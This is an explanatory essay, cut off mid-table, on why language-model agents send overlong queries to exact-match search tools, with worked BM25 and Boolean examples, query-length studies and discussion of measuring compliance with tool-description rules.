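# Why language-model agents ignore the limits of their search tools, and whether explicit guidelines help

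## How search tools match words and how agents are told about it

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers let it look things up by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. Search is among the most common tools and may cover a company's documents, a code base or an archive of court rulings. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results before it decides what to do next.

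Some search tools look for texts close in meaning to the query. Others do exact-match search, which returns only texts that contain the query's words, or the whole string, as typed, so a single word that the relevant texts don't contain can leave the agent with no results. Developers often explain this in the instructions they give the model. Agents still send these tools long descriptive queries, phrased like questions to a person, and get few or no results.

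Exact matching is still used because it needs little setup and is precise. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives its question-answering agent a keyword tool that scans the texts at query time, so no keyword index has to be built in advance. Someone looking for a surname or a part number usually wants exactly that string. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, currently supplies pattern-matching and keyword-ranking search for agents that must find the right tool in a large catalogue, and developers can add search by meaning themselves.

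### One search, from start to finish

Take an agent with access to the files of a city's engineering department, and a user who asks it why the bridge is shut. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle that follows:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's question together with a definition of each tool.
2. The model replies with a request instead of an answer. The request names the tool and fills in its parameters, for example `{"query": "cable corrosion"}`.
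3. The program runs the search. The model never runs anything itself.
4. The program adds the search results to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model reads the results and either requests another search or answers the user.

Du and colleagues use a deliberately simple version of the same loop. Their agent calls one tool per turn, and when it reaches the turn limit, the program prompts it to answer from what it has found so far.

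The model sees the definition that the developer wrote and the results that come back, but not the search engine's code. For the rest, it relies on what it learned in training about how search boxes usually behave. If the engine requires every word to match, the model can find this out only by reading it in the definition or inferring it from a string of empty results.

Software can automatically check the format of a search request. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a strict mode in which the arguments always fit the declared format, so a parameter that should hold a text string will hold one. But this check doesn't test whether the query will find anything, so a twelve-word string is as valid as a two-word one.

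### Where a guideline can stand

Here, a guideline is an explicit written rule for using a tool, such as "use at most three words". It can be put in several places.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that whoever runs the agent (the operator) places before the conversation. It usually covers the agent's whole job, so a rule about search queries appears among rules about tone, citations and when to stop.

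The tool description is the text and parameter list that explain to the model what a tool does and how to call it. Each parameter can have its own description, so developers can put a rule about query length next to the name of the query field. Anthropic also lets developers attach example inputs to a tool. A two-word example query also encourages short queries, though it isn't a rule.

Developers fill in tool definitions and the operator's system prompt in separate fields, but Anthropic's software joins them into a single prompt, with the definitions first. The model therefore receives a rule in a parameter description and a rule in the system prompt as parts of the same text, before the user's first message.

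An error message, by contrast, arrives after the model has acted. The program can return any text as the result of a call, including advice. When the agent built by Du and colleagues tries to open a passage it has already read, the tool returns a short notice to that effect instead of the passage. A search tool could similarly respond to a zero-hit query, one for which the engine finds no exact match, by explaining that every word in the query has to occur. A search that finds nothing has not malfunctioned, so it produces no such message unless the developer adds one. Without it, the model gets an empty list, which doesn't show whether the collection lacks the answer or the query was a bad one.

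A system can use several of these places at once. In Du and colleagues' agent, one line of the system prompt states that the keyword tool matches exactly, the tool description limits each keyword to three words, and the parameter description repeats that limit.

### Two queries, four kinds of matching

Suppose the engineering department's files include these two invented texts. The first is a memo and holds the answer:

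> Divers found cable corrosion at the north anchorage. The crossing stays shut until the strands are replaced.

The second is a traffic notice about something else:

> Traffic report: the bridge was closed to lorries on Monday after an inspection of the road surface.

The agent might type a short query, `cable corrosion`, or a twelve-word one, `cable corrosion inspection report explaining why the bridge was closed to traffic`. The long query describes what the user wants well, and a human archivist would do better with it than with the short one.

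**Literal string.** The simplest tool looks for the query as one unbroken run of characters, like the "find" command in a text editor. The short query finds the memo. The long query finds nothing, as it would in almost any collection, because a document would have to contain that exact twelve-word sequence.

The keyword tool of Du and colleagues is slightly more forgiving. It takes a list of keywords and looks for each one separately as a literal string. To score a text, it multiplies the number of times each keyword occurs by the keyword's length in characters, then adds up the results. Length counts because longer keywords are assumed to be more specific. The memo scores 15 for `cable corrosion`. Scores depend a lot on how the agent divides its query into keywords. If it enters the twelve-word query as a single keyword, both texts score zero, but if it enters `cable corrosion`, `bridge`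 and `traffic` as three keywords, the memo scores 15 and the notice 13.

**Boolean search** is exact-match search in which AND, OR and NOT specify which words a text must or must not contain. When AND joins the words, a text must contain all of them, in any order and at any distance apart. The short query again finds the memo. The long query again fails, because the memo lacks "inspection", "bridge" and "closed" (its author wrote "crossing" and "shut"), and the notice lacks "cable" and "corrosion". Some engines treat the spaces between words as AND, so an agent can write a very strict Boolean query without typing an operator.

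People had trouble with this too. Clarke and Smucker (2026) recount in *Boolean queries are all you need?* that Boolean search worked well for librarians and other trained searchers but badly for nearly everyone else, and that general-purpose search had largely abandoned it by the turn of the century.

**BM25.** What took its place was ranking, and BM25 is the standard keyword ranking formula. It does not require every query word to match. It adds up credit for the words that do, with more credit for rare ones. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of how likely a text is to be relevant. With the usual measure of rarity filled in, the score of a text $d$ for a query $q$ is

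$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\,\in\,q,\;t\,\in\,d}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

The sum runs over the query words $t$ that occur in the text, so a query word missing from the text does not change the sum.

The logarithm measures how rare a word is. $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $df_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text, such as "the", gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. A rarer word, such as "corrosion", gets a much larger weight.

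The fraction grows each time the word is repeated, but by less each time. $tf_{t,d}$ counts how often the word occurs in the text, and the constant $k_1$ sets how fast the growth levels off. With $k_1$ at 1.2, in a text of average length, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's full weight, two give 63% and ten give 89%. Even a text that repeats "bridge" two hundred times can't get more than the full weight.

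The bracket corrects for length, since long texts contain more of every word. $dl$ is the length of the text, $avdl$ the average length in the collection, and $b$ sets the strength of the correction from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With $b$ at 0.75, a single occurrence in a text of twice the average length earns 32% instead of 45%. The theory does not fix the two constants. *Okapi BM25*, a page of a textbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2008, gives 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for $b$ as reasonable values from experiments. (Many published versions also multiply the fraction by $k_1+1$, which scales all the scores alike and leaves the order of results as it was.)

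Suppose the collection has 10,000 texts, and the memo and the notice are both of average length. "Cable" occurs in 100 texts and "corrosion" in 50; "inspection", "bridge" and "traffic" in 500 each; "closed" in 1,000 and "report" in 2,000; and "the", "was" and "to" in practically all. For the short query, the memo scores 4.5 and the notice scores zero. For the long query, the memo's score stays at 4.5, because it contains none of the added words that carry any weight. The notice contains "inspection", "report", "bridge", "closed" and "traffic", so its score rises to 5.9 and it wrongly ranks above the memo.

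Extra words dilute a ranked search by raising the scores of other documents. They did not lower the memo's score, and an agent that reads past the top result can still find it in second place.

The size of the harm from dilution is less clear in practice than the example suggests. *Necessary and Frequent Terms in Queries* (Jiang and Allan, 2014) tested how much dropping unhelpful words could improve the results of 250 queries. The best possible choice of words raised the quality of the top ten results from 0.438 to 0.514, on a scale that ends at 1. But making that choice required knowing which documents were relevant, and people asked to judge the words in advance did poorly. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (Pal, Mitra and Bhattacharya, 2015) found that longer queries did better on average. It compared three versions of 150 search topics: the title alone, the title with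 a description, and both with a further paragraph on what counts as relevant. Average precision, a measure of how high the relevant documents rank, rose from 0.218 for the titles to 0.256 and 0.257 for the longer versions, even though the longest were full of weak words such as "document" and "relevant". Neither paper tested BM25 itself, but both used ranking methods that, like BM25, do not require every word to match. Under ranking, then, a longer query adds useful information as well as noise, and in the test by Pal and colleagues the benefit outweighed the harm on average.

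**Dense retrieval.** Here the query and the text need not share any words. A neural network turns each text, or each sentence of it, into a vector (a long list of numbers), and its training has pushed passages of similar meaning towards vectors that point in similar directions. The network does the same to the query, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(v_s,v_q)=\frac{v_s\cdot v_q}{\lVert v_s\rVert\,\lVert v_q\rVert}$$

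The second search tool that Du and colleagues provide compares the query with every sentence and scores each passage by its best-matching sentence.

"The crossing stays shut" and "the bridge was closed" share only the word "the", but they should get similar vectors. The long query may well be closer to the memo than the short one, since `cable corrosion` alone fits a text about undersea telephone lines just as well. But a query that covers several subjects can end up with a vector that isn't close to any of them. A full description of the thing wanted is still a sensible input to this kind of engine, and Du and colleagues ask their agent for one when it uses the dense tool. In the same conversation, the agent is supposed to give the keyword tool one to three words per keyword.

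### What AND does to a long query

We can roughly estimate how often a Boolean AND query misses relevant texts. Suppose each query word occurs in a relevant text with probability 0.7, independently of the other words. A query of $n$ words then matches a given relevant text with probability $0.7^n$. If the collection holds five relevant texts, the query matches at least one of them with probability $1-(1-0.7^n)^5$.

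| Words in the query | One given relevant text survives | At least one of 5 survives | At least one of 500 survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 34% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 6% | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 7% | 99.9% |

The last column shows why the problem can stay hidden. If a subject has hundreds of relevant texts, a sloppy query will still find one of them. Zhao and Callan (2012), in *Automatic term mismatch diagnosis for selective query expansion*, similarly note that human searchers often miss most of the relevant documents without noticing, and that this matters mainly when few documents cover what they want. That is usually the case when an agent searches a private archive for one particular memo.

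These numbers are illustrative. The 0.7 is a round figure of about the right size, but real words vary widely. Of the 663 query words that Jiang and Allan examined, 18.5% occurred in every relevant document and 44.8% in at least four-fifths of them, while 33% occurred in fewer than half. They had already removed common words like "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "cables" counted as "cable". The remaining queries averaged fewer than three words, yet half of them had at least one word that most of the relevant documents lacked. Joining the words of such a query with AND would therefore miss most of the relevant documents.

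Real words are also not independent. A text that contains "corrosion" is more likely than most to contain "cable" or "anchorage", so long queries should do somewhat better than the table shows. Filler words rarely prevent a match, since nearly every text of any length contains "the" and "was", which leaves perhaps eight words in the twelve-word bridge query that could rule out a text. These effects are too small to make that query work, but they do make the table a better guide to how steeply the percentages fall than to their exact values.

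A Boolean query can also be long, as long as it doesn't join many words by AND. Joining words by OR makes a query more tolerant, because a text needs to contain only one of them. Clarke and Smucker print a query that a language model wrote about the social issues in goth rock. It requires the phrase "goth rock" and any one of six words such as "society", "political" and "themes". Under the table's assumptions, twelve words arranged as four groups of three alternatives, with the groups joined by AND, match a given relevant text 90% of the time, against 1.4% for the same twelve words all joined by AND. The grouped query also lets through more irrelevant texts. The goth rock example shows that a language model can write for a strict engine, at least when it has received instructions on the query language, as this one had.

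For a plain AND tool, the remedy is even simpler, which is to search for two or three distinctive words and leave out the rest. Operators can and do write this in one sentence, in any of the places where a guideline can go. Yet the agent still enters its twelve-word description. Why does it write as if its prompt didn't explain how the tool matches words, and would a more explicit explanation help?

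## What agents type into search tools, and what counts as ignoring a rule

Agents sometimes write queries as long as the twelve-word one about the bridge, though most are shorter. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it, including search queries that people normally never see. Almost all of these queries had fewer than 10 to 15 terms. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20, so the chatbots condensed the prompts rather than just pasting them into the search box. But their queries were longer than the 2 to 4 terms that Amani and colleagues give as typical of people.

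The figure for people comes from Michael Bendersky and Bruce Croft's 2009 analysis of a month of searches on MSN, then Microsoft's search engine. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports that the roughly 15 million queries averaged 2.4 words, with 90.3% under five words and 99.9% under twelve. About one query in a thousand was as long as the bridge query. The log is old, though, and Bendersky and Croft already noticed that queries were getting longer, so people today may well type more.

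People also type more when they ask a full question, and the difference in length between their queries and agents' queries then mostly disappears. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave questions from three public collections to three small agents trained to search, and recorded every query the agents sent to a BM25 engine. The table shows average lengths in words.

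| Question collection | Original question | Search-R1, larger model | Search-R1, smaller model | AutoRefine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 15.7 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| MS MARCO (short factual questions) | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Researchy Questions (open-ended questions) | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

On two of the collections, the agents' queries were about as long as the original questions. On HotpotQA they were shorter (the paper describes them as slightly longer, but its figures show the opposite). Question words such as "why" and "who" were also 25–50% less common in the queries than in the questions, so the queries were somewhat closer to keyword searches. All three agents ran on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger general-purpose models may behave differently.

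When a search tool joins words by AND, a long query is likely to miss relevant texts, whether or not people would type one that long. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate, where each word has a 70% chance of occurring in a relevant text, a six-word query finds a given relevant text only 12% of the time.

### How queries change from one step to the next

A long first query does little harm if the agent shortens it after a failure. The largest body of evidence on what agents do next comes from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.44 million requests made between June and December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a search service that outside developers can connect to their agents. To group the requests into 3.97 million sessions, the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether a query continued an earlier one from the same internet address,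 and they started a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes. A language model then labelled a sample of the sessions by purpose and each step by how the query had changed.

Queries averaged 7.6 words in sessions that looked for facts, which made up 89% of the labelled sessions. They averaged 10.6 words in how-to sessions and 12.7 in sessions that called for comparison or analysis. The steps divided as follows:

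| How the new query differs from the last | Share of steps | Average change in length | Overlap in results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to another aspect of the topic | 37.1% | +0.04 words | 7% |
| Repeats the query, exactly or nearly | 32.2% | −0.08 words | 78% |
| Narrows it by adding conditions | 21.8% | +1.47 words | 23% |
| Broadens it by dropping conditions | 9.0% | −2.42 words | 23% |

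The net change in query length averages less than a tenth of a word per step when each kind of step is weighted by how common it is. Queries at the end of a session are therefore about as long, on average, as those at the start.

Agents narrowed their queries more than twice as often as they broadened them, which Ning and colleagues call a "drill-down" bias. Nearly half of the broadening steps were immediately followed by a narrowing one. In fact-seeking sessions, repetition grew over the session, reaching 43% of steps by the ninth query. Amani and colleagues found that the commercial chatbots also narrowed their searches, and that their later queries tended to add exact dates, places and names.

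On an AND engine, this would be one of the worst ways to respond to an empty result. An added word can only remove texts from the results, and a near-repeat mostly fails for the same reason as the original query. But DeepResearchGym uses dense retrieval, which returns the nearest texts even if they match poorly. An agent on that service has little reason to shorten its queries, and a fuller description may well improve the results. So the log is good evidence of how agents search when long queries still return results, but weak evidence of what they would do after a query with no hits. It also doesn't record which models sent the requests or what instructions they had. The requests came from only 558 addresses, so a few heavy users could have shaped the averages.

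Ning and colleagues also checked where new query words came from. On average, 54% of the words an agent added at a step had already appeared in texts that earlier searches in the session returned. For narrowing steps, the figure was 78%. This doesn't prove that the agent took the words from those texts, since web pages contain many words and some will match by chance. If agents do pick up vocabulary this way, though, an empty result wastes a search and also gives the agent no new words for the next one. An agent that keeps getting empty lists can't learn from its results that the memo's author wrote "crossing".

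### A map search that found nothing

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 621 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and maps, with 77 tools. It divided the agents' work on the map tasks into four stages: a broad search for candidates, a detailed look at some of them, a choice, and a final check. About half of the errors occurred in the broad search, especially when the agent searched by keyword. Some of these searches returned the wrong places and others returned nothing.

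Du, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks for places in the Chinese city of Shaoxing. Its query, translated into English, was "Yuecheng District, Shaoxing, Scenic spots and stone bridges near Changqiao Zhijie". The tool, a place search on Google Maps, returned no results, and they attribute this to keywords that were too restrictive.

The query combines a district, a city, two kinds of attraction and a street. A map entry for a single old bridge would probably contain its name and address, but not the words "scenic spots" or "near". The agent could have done better with two of the benchmark's other map tools, one that converts an address into coordinates and one that finds places within a given radius of a point. It could have located the street first and then searched for `stone bridge` within a set radius, instead of putting "near" in the query.

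The query was poor, but it's hard to say that the agent ignored a rule. The benchmark's tool list describes this tool as performing "a fuzzy search for places", and "fuzzy" normally means that a search tolerates inexact wording. If the agent received that description, it had no reason to expect that a few extra words would make the search return no results. The wording may not even have been the cause, since the map may have had no suitable entry near that street.

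Du, Zhang and colleagues also report that 22.4% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly. That figure covers tool use in general, so it provides little evidence about query wording. Their scheme has a separate category for calls that run correctly but return nothing useful, and the Shaoxing search seems to belong there.

### Five cases that look alike in a log

Suppose the engineering department's search tool joins all words by AND, and the bridge memo is the only text that answers the user's question. The log records each query and the number of texts it found. These five entries are invented:

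| What the prompt contained | Query | Texts found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Searches the department's files." | `why is the bridge shut` | 0 |
| "Finds files by meaning. Describe what you need in a full sentence." | `I need documents about damage to the bridge cables` | 0 |
| "Every word must occur in the text. Use at most three words." | `inspection findings about cable corrosion behind the bridge closure` | 0 |
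| The same three-word rule | `bridge closure cause` | 0 |
| The same three-word rule | `cable corrosion at the north anchorage` | 1 |

The agent broke a rule in only two of the five searches, including the one that succeeded. A reader who sees just the last two columns might wrongly conclude that it keeps ignoring the tool's limits and got lucky once.

**The agent was not told the rule.** The query `why is the bridge shut` broke no rule, because the prompt contained none. To establish this, an investigator needs the complete text the model received before it wrote the query, including the system prompt and every tool definition. A warning in the developer's documentation counts only if the program also put it in the prompt. The developer can fix the problem by adding the rule to the prompt.

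**The agent was told something false.** The agent followed its instructions exactly when it requested documents about cable damage. A tool's description can become false when developers replace a dense engine with a keyword one and forget to update the description. Nobody can detect this by reading the prompt, so someone has to test the engine. They can search for two words that a known file contains, then add a third that it lacks. If the file disappears from the results, the engine requires every word.

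The prompt correctly stated a three-word limit, but the agent's query about inspection findings has nine words. This is enough to show that the agent disobeyed the rule, but not why. The model may have misread the rule, or it may have understood it and still written the kind of query it usually writes. An investigator can look for the rule in the model's written reasoning, where that is available, or ask the model under the same prompt how many words a query may have. If it answers "three" and then types nine, it probably didn't lack the information, and stating the same limit more clearly is less likely to help.

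**The agent followed the rule but guessed the wrong words.** The query `bridge closure cause` has three words, as instructed, but none of them occurs in the memo. An investigator can discover this only by comparing the query with the memo, and so has to know which text the search should have found. Jiang and Allan's data showed how common such mismatches are, even in short queries. The agent needs to try synonyms or use a tool that does so for it, and a stricter word limit would not help.

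**The agent broke the rule harmlessly.** The query `cable corrosion at the north anchorage` is twice the permitted length, but every word of it is in the memo, perhaps because the user had copied the phrase from another document. The user still gets the right answer. An operator who wants to know whether the agent follows instructions should nevertheless count this as a violation, since the next six-word query may include a word that is missing from the document it is meant to find.

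### Measuring obedience

The zero-hit rate, the share of queries that find nothing, is easy to calculate from a log, but it mixes these cases together. Suppose an agent with the three-word rule makes 100 searches:

| | Found something | Found nothing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeyed the rule | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Broke the rule | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The zero-hit rate (45%) is an unreliable estimate of how often the agent broke the rule (40%), even though the two numbers are close. Of the 45 empty searches, 20 had obeyed the rule, and 15 of the 40 violations found something, so the zero-hit rate misses them. The rate also depends on the engine. If the developer switched to BM25, the same 100 queries would almost never come back empty, but 40 of them would still break the rule.

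Query length is more closely related to a word limit, but it's also only a proxy for violations. Some long queries are good Boolean searches, like the one about goth rock, and the per-keyword limit in *A-RAG* can allow a nine-word request. Averages also hide violations. An agent that alternates between one-word and five-word queries averages three words but breaks a three-word limit half the time.

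The three studies of query length recorded what agents typed into engines that tolerate long queries, but didn't test whether agents obey a rule about wording. Amani and colleagues tested how search instructions affect the decision to search, using instructions extracted from published copies of three OpenAI models' system prompts. Those instructions cover when to search the web, but not how to word a query, so a ten-word query from one of these models isn't evidence that it ignores instructions.

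The direct measure is the compliance rate, the share of the occasions on which a rule applies in which the agent obeys it:

$$\text{compliance rate}=\frac{\text{occasions on which the agent obeyed the rule}}{\text{occasions on which the rule applied}}$$

To calculate it, a researcher has to decide for each search whether the rule applied and whether the query obeyed it. "Use at most three words" applies to every search, and a program can count the words, but it has to split the query the same way the search engine does. If the program splits only at spaces, it counts `bridge-closure-cause-report` as one word, while an engine that also splits at hyphens counts four.

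The rule "If a search finds nothing, try again with fewer words" can also be checked, but it applies only after a search returns no results. An agent that never gets an empty result has no compliance rate for this rule, and counting its searches as compliant would inflate the score. An agent that gives up after an empty result is harder to classify, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether giving up breaks the rule.

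"Use distinctive keywords" has no such test. The word "inspection" probably isn't distinctive in an engineering archive, but it would be in a collection of poetry. A person or another language model would have to judge each query, and the resulting rate would partly reflect the judge's opinion. Operators who want to know whether a guideline works therefore have a reason to put a number in it.

The compliance rate also depends on whether it is measured per search or per task. An agent that follows the rule in 90% of its searches, independently each time, completes five searches without a violation only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Two studies of the same agent could appear to disagree because one reports 90% and the other 59%.

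A compliance rate also needs a baseline, the rate when the prompt omits the rule, because an agent's queries may satisfy the rule anyway. If 60% of queries have three words or fewer when the prompt sets that limit, and 55% do when it doesn't, the instruction accounts for only five percentage points.

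## The view that clear instructions solve the problem

The easiest way to fix overlong queries is to change the text that describes the search tool. This doesn't require retraining the model or replacing the search engine, and a better description reaches every agent that uses the tool. The argument for this remedy is that agents rarely receive a clear rule about searching, so their overlong queries are seldom a case of ignoring one.

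The argument starts from the tool's definition. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, notes that before a call, this definition is "everything the model knows about what a tool ...". If it reads only "Searches the department's files", a full description of the wanted memo is a reasonable query to try, since most search boxes now tolerate long queries. On this view, the twelve-word bridge query would have worked well in a different search engine, and one more sentence in the definition would have prevented the mistake.

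Vague tool definitions seem to be common. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) attributes wrong or skipped tool calls to ambiguous names, overlapping tools and missing argument types. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 856 tools from 103 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and had a language model grade each description against a rubric. It found at least one fault in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Unstated limitations and missing usage guidelines were among the most frequent faults, and leaving out a sentence about exact matching would count as one of these. A rubric that fails nearly every description is probably strict, and some of the faulty descriptions may work well enough, but search tools that don't mention their limits still appear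 to be common.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tool that looks up share prices. Its description offers a choice between a period and "start and end", but its parameter list omits start and end. In their scenario, a user asks about last March and the model requests several years of prices, because a broad period is the only option that is clearly available. A second version of the tool has `start_date` and `end_date` fields, with the date format specified for each, and the model then requests only the dates it needs.

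If missing information is the main cause of bad queries, they should become rare once the prompt states the rule clearly.

### What Anthropic changed

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent plans research and sends other agents to search the web and the user's documents. The engineers watched the agents work step by step in simulations with the real prompts and tools. Among other faults, they saw that agents often defaulted to "overly long, specific queries" that returned few results. They then prompted the agents to start with short, broad queries, look at what was available, and narrow the search from there.

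This advice would suit an AND engine well. Ning and colleagues found that agents narrow their queries more than twice as often as they broaden them, which is harmful if the first query finds nothing. An agent that starts with `corrosion` has room to narrow, because in the earlier example that word alone matches 50 of the department's files. Adding `cable` reduces the number. If a third word then empties the list, the agent knows to remove that word, whereas an agent that started with twelve words wouldn't know which to remove.

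Anthropic gives no figures for query length before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The word "default" could mean either that agents write long queries when nobody has told them otherwise, as this view holds, or that they have a habit that the prompt must continually counteract.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, describes a more specific case. When the company launched its web search tool, the engineers noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased and worsened the results. They say they corrected this by improving the tool description, but they don't report how often Claude added the year afterwards. On an AND engine the same habit would do more harm, since the extra word alone would exclude the bridge memo.

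Anthropic also automated this kind of repair. According to the June post, engineers built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description so that other agents would avoid the bugs and quirks it found. Later agents that had the new description completed their tasks in 40% less time. This is good evidence that descriptions matter, but it concerns tool use in general, and the time saved could have come from better queries or from avoiding calls that were bound to fail.

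### One guideline taken apart

The keyword tool in *A-RAG* has one of the most detailed published guidelines for exact-match search. Du and colleagues put most of it in the tool description:

| Part of the guideline | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| How the engine matches | The tool looks for each keyword literally and separately, and ignores capitals |
| A limit that a program can check | One to three words per keyword |
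| Good examples | Names, technical terms and key concepts, such as "Albert Einstein" and "photosynthesis" |
| Bad examples with replacements | Instead of "when did World War 2 start", use "World War 2" and "1939" |
| A fitting input field | A list called `keywords`, where many search tools have a single `query` |
| An alternative | The second search tool, which matches by meaning, is for cases where keyword search fails or the exact wording is unknown |

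This closely follows the advice in Anthropic's September post, which recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, explaining any special query format, and giving parameters unambiguous names. The list field may help as much as the written rule, because it encourages the model to split a question into keywords, whereas a field called `query` encourages it to enter the whole question. But nothing enforces the limit, so an agent can still enter a whole sentence as one keyword.

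The tool's scoring rule shows what happens if it does. For a passage $c$ with text $T_c$ and a list of keywords $K$, it multiplies each keyword's count by its length in characters, $|k|$:

$$\text{score}(c,K)=\sum_{k\,\in\,K}\text{count}(k,T_c)\cdot|k|$$

One of the bad examples in the guideline is "the person who invented the telephone", which has 37 characters, so each exact match would add 37 points, far more than a short keyword would. But the passage "Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876" would score zero because it doesn't contain that phrase. The tool matches only whole keywords, so the shared word "telephone" adds nothing. If the agent enters `telephone` and `Bell` as two keywords, the passage scores 9 + 4 = 13.

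The guideline recommends `Alexander Bell` as the replacement for the long phrase. That keyword is within the three-word limit, but it also scores zero on this passage, because "Graham" comes between the two names there. So even an agent that copies the recommended example can get an empty result. The rule would be more accurate if it advised using only the surname when the full name is uncertain.

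The replacements also work only when the agent already has the answer. To search for "1939", for example, it must have the year the war began. That works for famous facts, but an agent asked why a bridge is shut has no particular reason to search for `cable corrosion`. It could instead search for the words in the question along with their synonyms, such as `bridge`, `crossing`, `closed` and `shut`. Under the formula, the memo scores 12 for "crossing" and "shut", and the traffic notice scores 12 for "bridge" and "closed". The search would return both, so the agent could read the memo. The tool allows this kind of search, but none of the examples in the guideline shows it.

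Du and colleagues measured how much each tool contributes by removing one at a time and testing accuracy on five sets of questions, with GPT-5-mini both answering the questions and judging the answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 72.6% without keyword search, and to 69.4% without search by meaning. On the other four sets, removing keyword search changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.1 percentage points. By a second measure, which checks whether the correct answer appears word for word in the response, the MuSiQue score stayed at 65.3% without keyword search. *GRASP* (2026) likewise found that removing search by meaning from another agent with both kinds of search hurt its performance much more than removing keyword search.

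These tests removed the whole keyword tool, so they can't show what the guideline added. The small drop could mean that agents used the tool badly, or that they used it well but the other tool could usually find the same passages. A test of the guideline would remove only the guideline and leave the tool in place.

Du and colleagues also reviewed 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue. They attributed 82 to errors in the chain of reasoning, and 28% of those, or about 23, to badly constructed queries. Bad queries therefore remained a substantial cause of failure despite the detailed guideline. However, the category covers both search tools and doesn't separate queries that broke the three-word rule from those that followed it but used the wrong words.

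### Instructions for a Boolean engine

Clarke and Smucker provide the best evidence that a model can learn to use a strict search engine from its prompt. They gave gpt-5.5 detailed instructions on a Boolean query language and how the engine ranks matches. The model could run queries, read extracts or whole documents, and grade each document's relevance from 0 to 3. It had up to 100 turns on each of 86 topics.

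Clarke and Smucker scored the results by NDCG@10, a standard measure of how good the first ten results are. It adds up the relevance grades of those results, giving less weight to lower places, and divides the sum by the best sum possible:

$$\text{NDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{best possible sum}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A document with grade 3 adds 3 points in first place but only 1.5 in third place. A perfect ordering scores 1.

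The agent scored 0.6863. Clarke's team had earlier entered several conventional systems in a public competition on the same topics. Two systems based on a variant of BM25 scored 0.3583 and 0.4581, a dense retriever scored 0.6177, and the best system, which used a language model to reorder results from many searches, scored 0.8199. So an agent with a strict engine can do well, at least when it can search many times.

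The comparison favours the agent because the final ranking orders documents by the agent's own relevance grades, so the score reflects its reading as well as its queries. The comparison may also be unfair to the agent, because it found many documents that nobody had graded in the competition. Clarke and Smucker had a separate language model grade these. If they count as irrelevant instead, the agent's score drops to 0.5340. The test collection was also public while the model was in training, and Clarke and Smucker call their results exploratory.

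The agent kept some old habits in its queries. Its goth rock query included "society", "issues" and "addressed", all taken from the question "what society issues did goth rock address". These words did no harm because the agent had joined them to other words with OR. In its slower queries, the agent also searched for phrases that people would be unlikely to try, such as "make this issue known". People who had written queries for this kind of engine tended to choose common phrases like "united states". Clarke and Smucker noticed the difference because 59% of the agent's queries took more than a second, whereas a typical human query took less than a tenth of a second. They traced the delay to a flaw in the engine, which they have since fixed.

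An unusual phrase in an OR group does little harm beyond taking extra time, but joined by AND it could exclude every relevant text. The instructions taught the model how to write a valid query, but its search terms still differed from those of experienced searchers. An unfamiliar syntax may also be easier to follow than a word limit. The model can't write a query in this syntax without consulting the instructions, whereas an ordinary text box accepts whatever the model would have typed anyway.

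### Before-and-after tests

None of these accounts compares how often agents followed a query rule with how often their queries would have met it without being told to. Several other studies compare agents given poor tool descriptions with agents given improved ones, but most measure whether the agent completed its task.

After grading their 856 descriptions, Hasan and colleagues used a language model to fix the faults and tested agents on a benchmark with the old and new versions. The new versions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents also took 67.46% more steps and did worse in 16.67% of the combinations of subject area and model. Removing the examples from the improved descriptions did not significantly hurt performance. This gives some reason to doubt that the long lists of examples in *A-RAG* are essential, although the result covers many kinds of tool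 and may not hold for exact-match search.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared poor and full descriptions of search tools. A fixed collection of web documents was divided by subject, and agents were given nine search tools, each covering one part. In a second version, the agents also had a tool that searched the whole collection. The questions were hard and often required many searches.

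| Model and tools | Accuracy, poor descriptions | Accuracy, full descriptions | Average tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
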